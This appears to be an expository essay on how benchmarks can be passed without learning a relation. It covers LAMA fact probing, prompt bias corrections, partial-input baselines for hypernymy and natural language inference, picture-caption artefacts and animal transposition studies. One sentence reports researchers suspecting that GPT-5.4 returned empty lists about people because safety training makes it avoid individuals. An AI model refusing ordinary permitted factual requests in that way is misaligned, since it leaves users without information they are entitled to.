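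The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after the second. The drop probably came mainly from the model's reliance on names, rather than from the remaining items being about more obscure subjects. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that received, in place of the subject's name, a vector learned from the subject's links and mentions in Wikipedia. It scored 29.1% on the full set and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN.

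On LAMA-UHN, however, the other rival rule, guessing the most common object, can still outscore a model. Zhong and colleagues report that this rule scores 23.8% on the Wikidata items, while the smaller BERT scores 21.8% with the original templates.

BERT may not have guessed the answer to every deleted item. It may have learned, for instance, that Marais spoke French. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts items separately for each model into exact recall, recall by a rule of thumb, guesswork and ordinary sentence completion. An example of a rule of thumb is inferring that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because the name sounds Swedish.

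### What the template supplies by itself

A template can also favour an answer before the model sees a subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this by blanking out the subject as well, so that the larger BERT had to complete "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, its answers without subjects correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers when the subjects were included.

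WIKI-UNI covers the same 41 relations as LAMA, but every object is the answer equally often. If BERT's answers followed the facts, they should have become equally varied. But in an average relation, its five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its responses, although the five most common correct answers covered only 7.8% of the items. BERT scored 16.5% on WIKI-UNI, compared with 30.4% on LAMA.

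Cao and colleagues conclude that scores on LAMA mostly measured how well a template's bias matched the answers. That may be too strong. WIKI-UNI has more rare answers, which would be harder even for an unbiased model, and the 16.5% score there is still about ten times what a fixed answer would get. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, tested how much bias alone would score. They found the smaller BERT's top answer for each template with the subject blanked out, then used that answer for every item. This scored only 5.2% on LAMA with the original templates, but up to 16.5% with prompts that other researchers had optimised by computer.

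### Optimised prompts

Petroni and colleagues argued that a LAMA score is a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better-worded prompt might bring out more facts. Other researchers therefore searched for better wordings, using separate sets of facts to choose among them.

Some of the highest-scoring templates no longer expressed the relation. For where a person worked, Cao and colleagues report that the template "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11%, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40%. The birthplace template did better because the birthplaces BERT predicted most often happened to match the distribution of workplaces in LAMA.

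Zhong and colleagues extended the search with a method called OptiPrompt. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector before processing it, so a prompt doesn't have to consist of words. OptiPrompt puts a few adjustable vectors around the subject and the gap, and tunes them to make the correct objects for 800 training facts as probable as possible. The model stays unchanged, and none of the training facts is in LAMA. OptiPrompt raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1% to 48.6%.

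Those extra facts don't necessarily show what BERT had already learned, because Zhong and colleagues found that the training facts helped to predict the test facts, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born. A simple classifier that didn't use BERT, and only counted which words in a subject's name go with which answers, got 24.6% of LAMA right. For "member of" it got 59.6%, apparently by learning to answer "FIFA" for any name containing "football".

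They then checked whether prompts could pick up such patterns. In one control, they replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, so that it held no facts, and optimised prompts for it as before. OptiPrompt still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the network give the most common training answer every time. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for strings of real word-pieces, got nothing right in this control. When they randomised only the vectors for the input words, both methods got some answers right.

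AutoPrompt's score of zero doesn't show that it avoids exploiting common training answers, because it learned to exploit them with the real BERT. Its prompt for "position held" was the subject's name followed by "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT completed it with "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. In six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts drew the most common training answer more than 95% of the time.

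Finally, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the word-counting classifier, or either of two randomised BERTs trained directly on the training facts, could predict it. The table includes LPAQA, a method that chooses among wordings found in text or made by paraphrase.

| Prompt | Hard facts (23,493) | Easy facts (10,546) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
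| Original template | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the original templates on easy facts and only 2 on hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from the training facts. OptiPrompt gained almost 9 points on hard facts, which suggests that it brought out some knowledge that the original wording had missed. The split can't show whether BERT knows a particular fact, because BERT may know an easy one, and a prompt may predict a hard one from a pattern that the three classifiers missed.

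None of this effort improved the results for capitals. The original templates got 68.0% on the two relations "capital" and "capital of", and the best OptiPrompt version got 60.7%.

### Wording that hides knowledge

Petroni and colleagues were right that a poor template can hide what a model has learned. LAMA's template for citizenship was "[X] is [Y] citizen", and its answer key listed countries. The sentence "Jens Evensen is ___ citizen" needs an adjective, and BERT filled in "Danish". Evensen was Norwegian, so this was wrong, but "Norwegian" would not have matched the key either. Cao and colleagues report a score of 0% for this template.

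Other answers were reasonable but didn't match the key. BERT completed "Snowdon is located in ___" with "Wales", which is true, but the key listed the continent. (With both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, its answer was "Antarctica".) BERT also lost a point for calling the English bulldog a subclass of "dogs" instead of "dog".

A tester can reduce such errors by putting a few solved examples before the question. Cao and colleagues found that examples mainly helped BERT identify the type of answer wanted, such as a city, but didn't help it choose the right city. A higher score with examples may therefore show only that the examples made the question clearer.

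The template's bias can also hide what a model has learned. When Xu and colleagues prompted BERT for the position the ice hockey player Tuukka Rask plays, it predicted "forward". After they corrected for the bias, it predicted "goaltender", which is correct.

### Correcting for the template

Their correction runs each template twice, with and without the subject. It takes the vector that the model computes for the gap in each case, subtracts one from the other, and converts the difference into scores for the possible answers. Since the last conversion is linear, this amounts to ranking each answer by the ratio

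P(answer | template and subject) / P(answer | template alone),

leaving aside any fixed score that the model gives to particular words. Suppose that without a subject "forward" has probability 0.5 and "goaltender" 0.02, and that with Rask's name they have 0.4 and 0.3. "Forward" is still the more probable answer, but its ratio is 0.8, while that of "goaltender" is 15.

On WIKI-UNI, the correction raised the smaller BERT's score with the original templates from 20.0% to 24.2%. On LAMA, it lowered the scores of all four kinds of prompt, from between 37% and 50% to between 31% and 34%. The uncorrected scores were higher than in earlier studies because the model chose only among answers of the right type. With Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, the correction raised the WIKI-UNI score from 27.5% to 31.9%.

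Xu and colleagues interpret the losses on LAMA as points the models shouldn't have received. Their evidence is that most of the lost answers were ones the templates favoured, up to about 90% for the optimised prompts. But a correction that went too far would also remove mostly those answers. Suppose another player really is a forward, and the model gives "forward" 0.6 and "goaltender" 0.03. The ratios are now 1.2 and 1.5, so the correction replaces a confident right answer with a wrong one.

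Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, combine a similar ratio with the use of many wordings. Their score, KaRR, compares the probability of object o given subject s and relation r with its probability when either of them is missing:

KaRR = √( P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ).

The researchers calculate each probability over several phrasings of the relation, almost six on average, and over alternative names for the subject and object, such as "Swan of Avon" for Shakespeare and "dramatist" for "playwright". If a model gives "playwright" a probability of 0.4 as Shakespeare's occupation, 0.02 after his name without a relation, and 0.01 as an occupation without a name, the first probability is 20 times the second and 40 times the third. KaRR is then √(20 × 40), or about 28. A model counts as knowing a fact if its score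 is above 22, a threshold they chose to match human judgements of one model, GPT-2 XL.

To test KaRR, Dong and colleagues made false facts by replacing the correct object with a wrong one that the template makes likely. Under the LAMA method, which looks only at the top answer, GPT-2 XL counted as knowing 3.8% of the false facts and the same share of the true ones. When any object among the top ten answers was accepted, it counted as knowing 64% of the false facts. Under KaRR, it counted as knowing 1.9% of the false facts and about 17% of the true ones. Under a simple average over the same wordings, it counted as knowing none of the false facts, but only 7.5% of the true ones.

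KaRR's formula can score a known fact too low when the answer is common. Suppose "French" has probability 0.3 as a native language when no person is named, and 0.05 after a particular person's name when no relation is given. Even if the model is certain of the answer, KaRR is only √(1/0.3 × 1/0.05), or about 8, so the fact counts as unknown. The ratio also doesn't remove guesses based on names, because an Italian-sounding name raises the probability of "Italian" just as knowledge about the person would. Finally, KaRR requires answer probabilities, which outside testers often can't get.

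Using many wordings doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sung and colleagues replaced biomedical subjects with synonyms and found that BERT's score changed less than that of any other system they tested. BERT also had the strongest template bias, so they attribute the stability of its score to BERT ignoring the subject.

### Probing current models

Several later probes apply these lessons. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses BEAR, a set of 7,731 items in 60 relations. The tester writes out a full sentence for each possible answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. This allows answers of more than one word. BEAR also balances how often each answer is correct, so a model that always gives the same answer scores poorly. However, a template's bias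 can still lower the model's score, and names can still help it answer correctly.

Wording still matters. Kissling and colleagues compared models' accuracy with their confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen sentence relative to its rivals. With a single wording, the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 12B differed from its accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and most models were overconfident. The researchers then averaged confidence over five wordings, counting any wording that led to a different answer as zero. A model that chose an answer with 90% confidence in only two of the five wordings would get a confidence of 36%. This reduced Gemma's average gap between confidence and accuracy to 5 points.

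*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) adds a check that LAMA lacked. A model should give the object for any wording of the relation, but not when the prompt expresses a different relation. A model that answers "Oslo" to every question about a person from Oslo would fail this check. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) instead removes selected facts from the training data and then tests the model on them, so a correct answer must have some other source.

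True answers that don't match the key also remain a problem. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) still uses facts from LAMA, but only from eight relations in which each subject has a single correct object. It adds more general versions of each answer so that testers can tell vague answers from wrong ones.

Testers can ask a current model to list all the facts it can about a subject, instead of asking about one relation at a time. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested 20 models this way in September and October 2026. The models listed facts as triples about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, and a separate language model checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. The check confirmed 84% of GPT-5.4's statements, but GPT-5.4 produced only 26% of the facts in the reference texts. No model produced more than 35%.

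These low figures depend heavily on how much a model writes, so they don't measure ignorance. An open question, like a badly worded template, can miss facts the model knows. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of the 500 subjects blank and produced 17% of the reference facts. With more reasoning, it left 15 blank and produced 31%. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it avoid talking about individuals.

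Models probably still guess from names, too. Giordano and Razniewski also asked three models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "International Airport of Andorra". GPT-5.4 made factual claims about 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout about 91. A name like that already suggests what the thing is and where it is. The same guesses about a real airport would count as correct facts, and the researchers didn't filter out real subjects with revealing names.

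## Can a system pass while ignoring part of the question?

A system can score well on a test of a relation while using only one of the two things in each question, even though it can't be judging the relation between them. Suppose a tester writes 195 true items like "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and 195 false ones like "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", where each false item names a large city that isn't a capital. A system that answers yes whenever the city is a capital gets every item right without using the country. If the tester instead makes the false items by pairing each country with another country's capital, the same system answers yes to every item and scores 50%.

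A partial-input baseline measures how well a system can score while ignoring part of the question. The tester hides part of every item, trains a simple system on what remains, and compares its score with the score from guessing. Linzen's baselines for word vectors use the same idea. The clearest examples of what can go wrong come from research on "is a kind of", the relation between dog and animal.

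### Classifiers for "is a kind of"

By 2015, several groups had trained classifiers to decide from word vectors whether x is a kind of y. The classifier received the two vectors joined end to end, or the difference between them, and learned from pairs labelled true or false. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) investigated whether such classifiers had learned a relation, in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*

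The experiments used five datasets. In BLESS, a true pair is a noun and its category, and the false pairs include parts, random nouns and other members of the same category. The Baroni set takes its true pairs from WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, and its false pairs come from shuffling the true ones. The other three sets cover looser kinds of inference, such as from "coat" to "warmth".

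In the first experiment, Levy and colleagues split each dataset at random and gave a classifier only the word y from each pair, so it could learn only which words had tended to be correct in training. They then added features from the word vectors. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of accepted pairs that are true) with recall (the share of true pairs accepted).

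| Dataset | Pairs | True pairs | Identity of y only | With vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 2,940 | 880 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| BLESS 2011 | 14,547 | 1,337 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Baroni 2012 | 2,770 | 1,385 | 0.638 | 0.802 |
| Turney 2014 | 1,692 | 920 | 0.644 | 0.747 |
| Levy 2014 | 12,602 | 945 | 0.302 | 0.370 |

The vectors added nothing on BLESS. *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) points out that 1,185 of its true pairs contain only 129 different ys, many of them general words such as "animal" and "object". A classifier that remembers those words needs little information from x.

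To prevent this, Levy and colleagues used a vocabulary-disjoint split. They randomly divided the words into training words and test words and discarded every pair that mixed the two, which removed about half of each dataset. If "animal" is a training word, no test pair contains it. The next table gives the scores on this split. The third column of scores is for a rule that accepts a pair when the vectors of x and y are similar enough. The last column gives the score for accepting every pair, which is 2p/(1 + p) when a share p of the pairs is true. Here p comes from the full datasets, so the last column is only approximate for the test pairs.

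| Dataset | y alone | Best classifier | Similarity of x and y | Accept every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.375 | 0.408 | 0.461 | 0.46 |
| BLESS 2011 | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.197 | 0.17 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.663 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.67 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.649 | 0.696 | 0.642 | 0.70 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.14 |

On four of the five datasets, a classifier given only y scored within five points of the best classifier. The exception was the Baroni set, where shuffling had put the same ys in both true and false pairs. There, the y-only classifier did no better than accepting every pair. On the Kotlerman and Turney sets, even the best classifier probably did no better than accepting every pair, so its scores there are poor evidence that it learned anything.

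A classifier can judge a y it has never seen because category words tend to have similar neighbours. Levy and colleagues found that the neighbours that counted most in y's favour included "any", "every" and "kinds of" before the word, and "such" after it, as in "fruit such as bananas". The classifiers had apparently learned the rival rule of accepting a pair if y is the sort of word that names a category.

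### Recombining true pairs

Levy and colleagues then tested the classifiers on false pairs that this rule would accept. They recombined the xs and ys of the true test pairs, leaving out any combination already listed as true. For example, (banana, fruit) and (dog, animal) would yield (banana, animal) and (dog, fruit). A classifier that has learned the relation should reject nearly all of these, while one that only checks whether x looks like an instance and y looks like a category should accept them about as often as it accepts true pairs.

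Across all the datasets and classifiers, the share of recombined pairs accepted was about 0.935 times the share of true pairs accepted. A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would therefore accept about 75% of the recombined ones. Some recombined pairs are true by accident, as when (cat, animal) and (dog, mammal) give (cat, mammal), but most probably cross categories, as (banana, animal) does. The classifiers were in effect accepting any item with any category, like the rule "any capital, any country".

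The cause was the way they combined the two vectors. A support vector machine, one of the types tested, judges a new pair (x, y) by its similarity to training pairs (xs, ys). When the vectors are joined end to end, the linear version computes this similarity as

K = x·xs + y·ys,

and when it uses the difference between the vectors, as

K = x·xs + y·ys − x·ys − y·xs.

Every term compares a word in the new pair with a word in the training pair. Neither formula contains x·y, which would measure how similar the new pair's own words are. The classifier can therefore detect that "banana" resembles "apple", the x of a true pair, and that "animal" was the y of another, but not that bananas and animals are unrelated.

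In fact, no linear classifier of this kind can judge all four of the example pairs correctly. Its score s is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y, so

s(banana, fruit) + s(dog, animal) = s(banana, animal) + s(dog, fruit).

Suppose the classifier accepts any pair with a score above zero. If it accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so the classifier also accepts at least one of the false pairs.

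This proof doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. Levy and colleagues tried two that use x·y, and the ratio fell from 0.935 to 0.618. At that ratio, a classifier that accepts 80% of the true pairs would still accept about 49% of the false ones, and overall scores improved only slightly. Levy and colleagues suspect that vectors built from each word's separate contexts may not contain the necessary information. From the phrase "fruit such as bananas", the vector for "fruit" records that it comes before "such" and the vector for "bananas" records that it comes after "such", but neither records that the two words shared the phrase.

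### What a vocabulary-disjoint split costs

The split removes a lot of data. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, built a set of 70,679 pairs, but only 28,295 remained after the split. They also argue that the split is stricter than most uses require, because a system in use has usually seen at least one of the two words before. In that case, knowing that "animal" is often a category legitimately helps.

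Their own method adds information that separate vectors lack. It uses Wikipedia sentences that contain both x and y, such as "Spelt is a species of wheat", to learn which connecting paths indicate the relation. With a random split, the best vector-only classifier had an F1 score of 0.746, and the combined method scored 0.901. With disjoint vocabularies, the scores were 0.637 and 0.700.

The combined method's score fell more than the vectors' did, although the method should have relied less on memorising words. Shwartz and colleagues attribute this to over-generalisation. With a random split, the method learned specific paths, such as "X is Y published" for magazines, but with disjoint vocabularies it learned only "X is Y", which also fits "chocolate is a big problem". A drop in score on such a split therefore doesn't measure memorisation alone. Reporting scores on both splits is more informative,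 and Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) supply both with *HyperLex*, a set of 2,616 word pairs that people rated for how far x is a type of y.

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz and colleagues found a much smaller drop than Levy and colleagues did. They discarded only about 30% of the pairs and kept roughly 90% of the rest for training, and they suggest that Levy's classifiers did badly partly because of too few training examples. But when they added 139 recombined pairs to a BLESS test, including (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), their best classifier accepted 121. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks true pairs above false ones, fell from 0.995 to 0.575.

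Mismatched pairs catch both a system that remembers particular words and one that has learned what category words look like in general. A vocabulary-disjoint split catches only the first, because the second can be trained on "device" and still recognise "appliance" as the same sort of word.

In *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, Vu and Shwartz (2018) multiplied the vectors of x and y coordinate by coordinate and gave the classifier the products, which it can add up to get the missing term, x·y. On ROOT09, a dataset that already includes mismatched pairs, the best linear classifier's F1 score with disjoint vocabularies rose from 66.0 to 77.9 (out of 100), while y alone scored 66.7. The gain was smaller on other datasets. On K&H+N, y alone scored 78.3, higher than the best linear classifier with the added features, at 76.1.

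Even on ROOT09, the gain may not come from learning "is a kind of". Vu and Shwartz found that the products mainly help separate related words from unrelated ones. A classifier could then follow the rule "y is a category, and x has something to do with it", which correctly rejects (banana, animal). To detect a classifier that uses this rule, a test needs pairs such as (orchard, fruit), where y is a category and the words are closely related, but an orchard isn't a kind of fruit.

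### Entailment judged from one sentence

Tests with whole sentences have the same weakness. In natural language inference, a system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a set of about 550,000 such pairs, online workers read photo captions and wrote a hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the test items right, while always giving the most common answer would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later set with more varied texts, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most common answer.

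The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody", "no" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. To write a hypothesis that might or might not be true, they tended to add a purpose, and to write one that had to be true, they tended to replace specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example changed two dogs running through a field to "animals outdoors" for entailment and to puppies running "to catch a stick" for the neutral case.

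Gururangan and colleagues then tested three full systems separately on the items their classifier had got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best system scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the systems relied heavily on the artefacts. The gap supports this, but a system that followed only the classifier's cues would have got every hard item wrong, so the best system must also have used the premise to some extent.

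Keeping only the hard items doesn't repair the dataset. If the tester deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a cue that the answer is not contradiction.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of baseline on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, it did better than always giving the most common answer. On SPR, a dataset about the roles people and things play in events, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a system given both sentences (80.6%). On the other four datasets, the classifier always gave the most common answer. That answer was right 85.3% of the time on one of them, ADD-1, so the best published score, 92.2%, was only about seven points higher.

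Test items written by language models can also contain cues to the answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers predict the labels well from the hypotheses alone in data written by three models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' data than on the human-written hypotheses in SNLI, so the models' writing may share patterns that differ from those in people's writing.

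### Puzzles and pictures

In a multiple-choice test, the options alone can reveal the answer. RAVEN, a 2019 dataset of computer-made puzzles, shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last cell missing, and the solver picks the missing cell from eight options. The program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct one. Suppose the correct option is a large black triangle. The wrong ones might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the correct one by choosing the most common size, colour and shape, without looking at the grid.

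Sheng Hu, Yuqing Ma and colleagues fixed this in a version called I-RAVEN. Their program changes one attribute of the correct option to make a second option, then changes another attribute in copies of both to make four, and a third in copies of all four to make eight. Each value of a changed attribute appears in four of the eight options, so a majority vote cannot identify the correct one.

Picture-caption tests had a different artefact: the wording of the captions could give away the answer. A typical item shows a photo and two captions, such as "a girl in white facing a man in black" and the same sentence with the colours swapped. A model can't choose correctly just by recognising the people and the colours. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined ten such tasks from existing benchmarks, using two programs that were given only the captions. One rated how plausible each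 caption was, the other rated its grammar, and each picked the caption it rated higher. On nine of the ten tasks, at least one of these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits an image.

The wrong captions were easy to spot because simple programs had made them by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, producing captions such as "The grass is eating the horse". For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent wrong captions and removed any that were true of the photo. For each item, they calculated the difference between the correct and wrong captions' scores for plausibility and for grammar. They discarded items until each pair of differences was as common as its opposite. For instance, an item in which the correct caption scores 0.2 higher for plausibility and 0.1 higher for grammar is balanced by one in which it scores lower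 by about the same amounts.

After this, both text-only programs scored between 49% and 50%. That result was by design, since the researchers had used the same two programs to select the items. It shows that the two known cues are gone, but another program might find a third.

After the repair, a popular training method that teaches CLIP to reject computer-made wrong captions also looked less effective. Hsieh and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 94.5% on old-style items with a replaced word, almost the human score of 95.3%. On the matching SugarCrepe items, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%, while people scored 98.7%. Much of the original gain probably came from learning to spot artificial captions.

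SugarCrepe++, a successor to SugarCrepe, gives each image two correct captions in different words, and a system must score both higher than the wrong one. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that this makes it harder to pass by using differences in wording alone. It also warns that many methods train on COCO, the source of both benchmarks' photos and captions.

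### Recent models without the picture

Current models can still answer many questions about images they haven't seen. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models got 49% to 60% of the items right without the image and 57% to 94% with it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it. Guessing among the options accounts for some of the 54.3%, but reporting only the 88.4% would greatly overstate how much the model got from the images.

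Some measures exaggerate the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. But five models have five chances at each question. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of five independent random guesses is right 97% of the time. A tester should compare each model's score with chance.

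Test designers can write questions that a system will usually get wrong if it ignores part of them. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it.

The fault also occurs in tests of causal judgement. Some benchmarks give an AI judge the record of an AI agent's failed run and ask it to name the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, replaying the run confirms a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the answer key follows a convention and usually marks the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always names the last step almost always matches this key, without using any information about what happened. When the test included only failures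 with a confirmed step, rules based on position scored close to chance.

Models can also make the opposite mistake, judging each part correctly but failing to connect them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this with *GEB-Bench*, in which a model matches a picture to the one story out of four with the same abstract pattern, such as recursion or tiling. On items where the model had separately named the pattern in the picture and in all four stories correctly, GPT-5.5 chose the right story only 76.0% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.7%. Many of the pictures fit more than one pattern, which could explain some of the errors. But on a small subset that a separate model judged unambiguous, the two models chose the right story only 84% and 81% of the time. This subset wasn't limited to items where the models had named the patterns correctly, but a simple rule that compared each model's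 own labels for the picture and the stories chose the right story 97% and 94% of the time.

### Which baselines to run, and how to read them

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual procedure. The tester chooses which part of the item to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a new model on the reduced training items and scores it on the reduced test items. For "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", there are at least four versions to try:

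| What the tester hides | A rule that could still succeed |
|---|---|
| The country | Accept any capital |
| The city | Accept if this country usually appears in true items |
| The words "the capital of" | Accept any closely associated city and country |
| Everything | Always give the commonest answer |

If an item has options or an image, the tester should also try the options alone and the question alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test of vision-language models, removes the image in one run and the question in another. Rules based on length or position are also worth trying, since they don't need the content.

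Training a new model matters because an existing one may refuse to guess. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models without an image answered "no" to every question and scored 50%. This score doesn't show that the questions are free of cues, because the models gave the same answer regardless of any cues. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty answer to 79% of the questions when it had no image.

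A high baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a particular system uses it (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). To find out, the tester can change the cue without changing the correct answer, or change the part that the system may be ignoring, and see whether the system's answer changes. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), Srikanth and Rudinger proposed altered items in 2022 to check whether models given both sentences ignore the premise. Levy's mismatched pairs provide the same check for word pairs.

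A system can pass without understanding the sentences even when a baseline that sees only one of them scores low. Feng and colleagues show this by adding a code word to each premise and hypothesis in SNLI. The two codes together give the label. For example, when the premise has code A, a hypothesis with code B means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral, but B, D and F have other meanings after a different premise code. A system that sees only one sentence does no better than chance, while a system that sees both can label every pair correctly from the codes alone.

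SNLI also contains a natural example. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% of the items right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the items it had previously missed. Given "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", the classifier correctly answered "contradiction", probably because people in captions tend to smile at cameras. No baseline restricted to one sentence could have detected this pattern.

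The shuffled capitals have a similar gap. Every city and every country appears in one true item and one false one, so a system can't pass by using only the city or only the country. (The tester should keep both items about a city on the same side of the training split. Otherwise a system that saw Paris in a true item can infer that the other Paris item is false.) But a system can still pass by judging only whether the city and country are associated, and catching this requires items like the one about Sydney. A test therefore needs both kinds of false item, scored separately. If half of the false items are of each kind, a system that accepts any capital gets about 75% overall, even though it accepts every shuffled pair.

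## What do matching tests from animal and child psychology add?

Psychologists faced these problems decades before AI researchers did. An animal can't explain why it chose one box over another, and psychologists in the 1930s couldn't find the reason in its brain, so they had to work out from its choices alone whether it had learned a relation. They mostly studied simple relations, such as "larger than" and "the same as", for which we can state a rival rule exactly and calculate its predictions.

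### Choosing the larger of two squares

Suppose an animal finds food under the larger of two squares until it reliably chooses that one. It may have learned to choose the larger square or a square of that particular size. To find out, the experimenter pairs the square it learned to choose with an even larger one. An animal that learned the particular size should choose the original square, while one that learned the relation should choose the new one. Animals and children often choose the new one, which psychologists call transposition.

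Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, took transposition as evidence that the animal responds to how the two things compare. *Experimental investigation of the relation of language to transposition behavior* (Kuenne, 1946) quotes him as writing that what matters about two colours is "their places in the system they compose".

In 1937 the psychologist Kenneth Spence replied that an animal could make the same choices without using the relation. In his theory, food builds a tendency to approach the rewarded size, and the lack of food builds a tendency to avoid the other size. Both tendencies spread to similar sizes, weakening as the difference in size grows. The animal chooses the square for which the tendency to approach most exceeds the tendency to avoid.

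Kuenne reproduces Spence's example, in which an animal learns to choose a square of 160 cm² over one of 100 cm². Each size in the series is 1.6 times the one before. The strengths below are invented to illustrate the calculation. Approach has a peak strength of 10 and avoidance a peak of 6, and each falls to 90%, 67% and 41% of its peak at one, two and three sizes away.

| Size of square | Approach | Avoidance | Total |
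|---|---|---|---|
| 62 cm² | 6.7 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 cm² (no food) | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 160 cm² (food) | 10.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 256 cm² | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 410 cm² | 6.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

This animal chooses 256 over 160. The 256 square loses 1.0 in approach but also 1.4 in avoidance, because it is further from the size that never had food. The animal also chooses 100 over 62. Both choices fit the rule "choose the larger", although the animal never compares the two sizes. But given 256 and 410, it chooses 256, the smaller one.

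The pair of 160 and 256 is therefore a conflict item for the rule "choose the familiar size", but not for Spence's rule. To test Spence's rule, the experimenter needs pairs further from the training sizes, where the totals either reverse or become too similar to guide a choice. Kuenne cites several experiments in which rats and chimpanzees chose by relative size less often as the pairs moved further from the training sizes, until their choices approached chance.

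### Near and far pairs

Kuenne used this distinction to test 44 children with mental ages from three to six. They learned to find a toy under the smaller of two squares, which measured 37.8 and 68.0 square inches. The near test used squares of 21.0 and 37.8, and the far test used squares of 2.0 and 3.6. In the table, a child passes if they chose the smaller square at least nine times out of ten.

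| Mental age | Children | Passed the near test | Passed the far test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Kuenne would have found little difference between the age groups with the near test alone. On the far test, the youngest children chose at random. Kuenne concluded that the youngest had learned in the way Spence described for animals, while the older children used words such as "smaller" to guide their choices. All 17 children who stated the rule aloud before the final questions passed the far test, compared with six of the 14 who stated it only when asked at the end. Three children failed the far test and seconds later correctly explained where the toy always was, apparently without noticing the contradiction.

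However, the age groups differed in how much training they needed as well as in their use of words. The youngest children needed 336 trials on average and the oldest only 71. The far squares also had about a nineteenth of the area of the training squares, so a three-year-old might have understood "smaller" without realising that the game was still the same.

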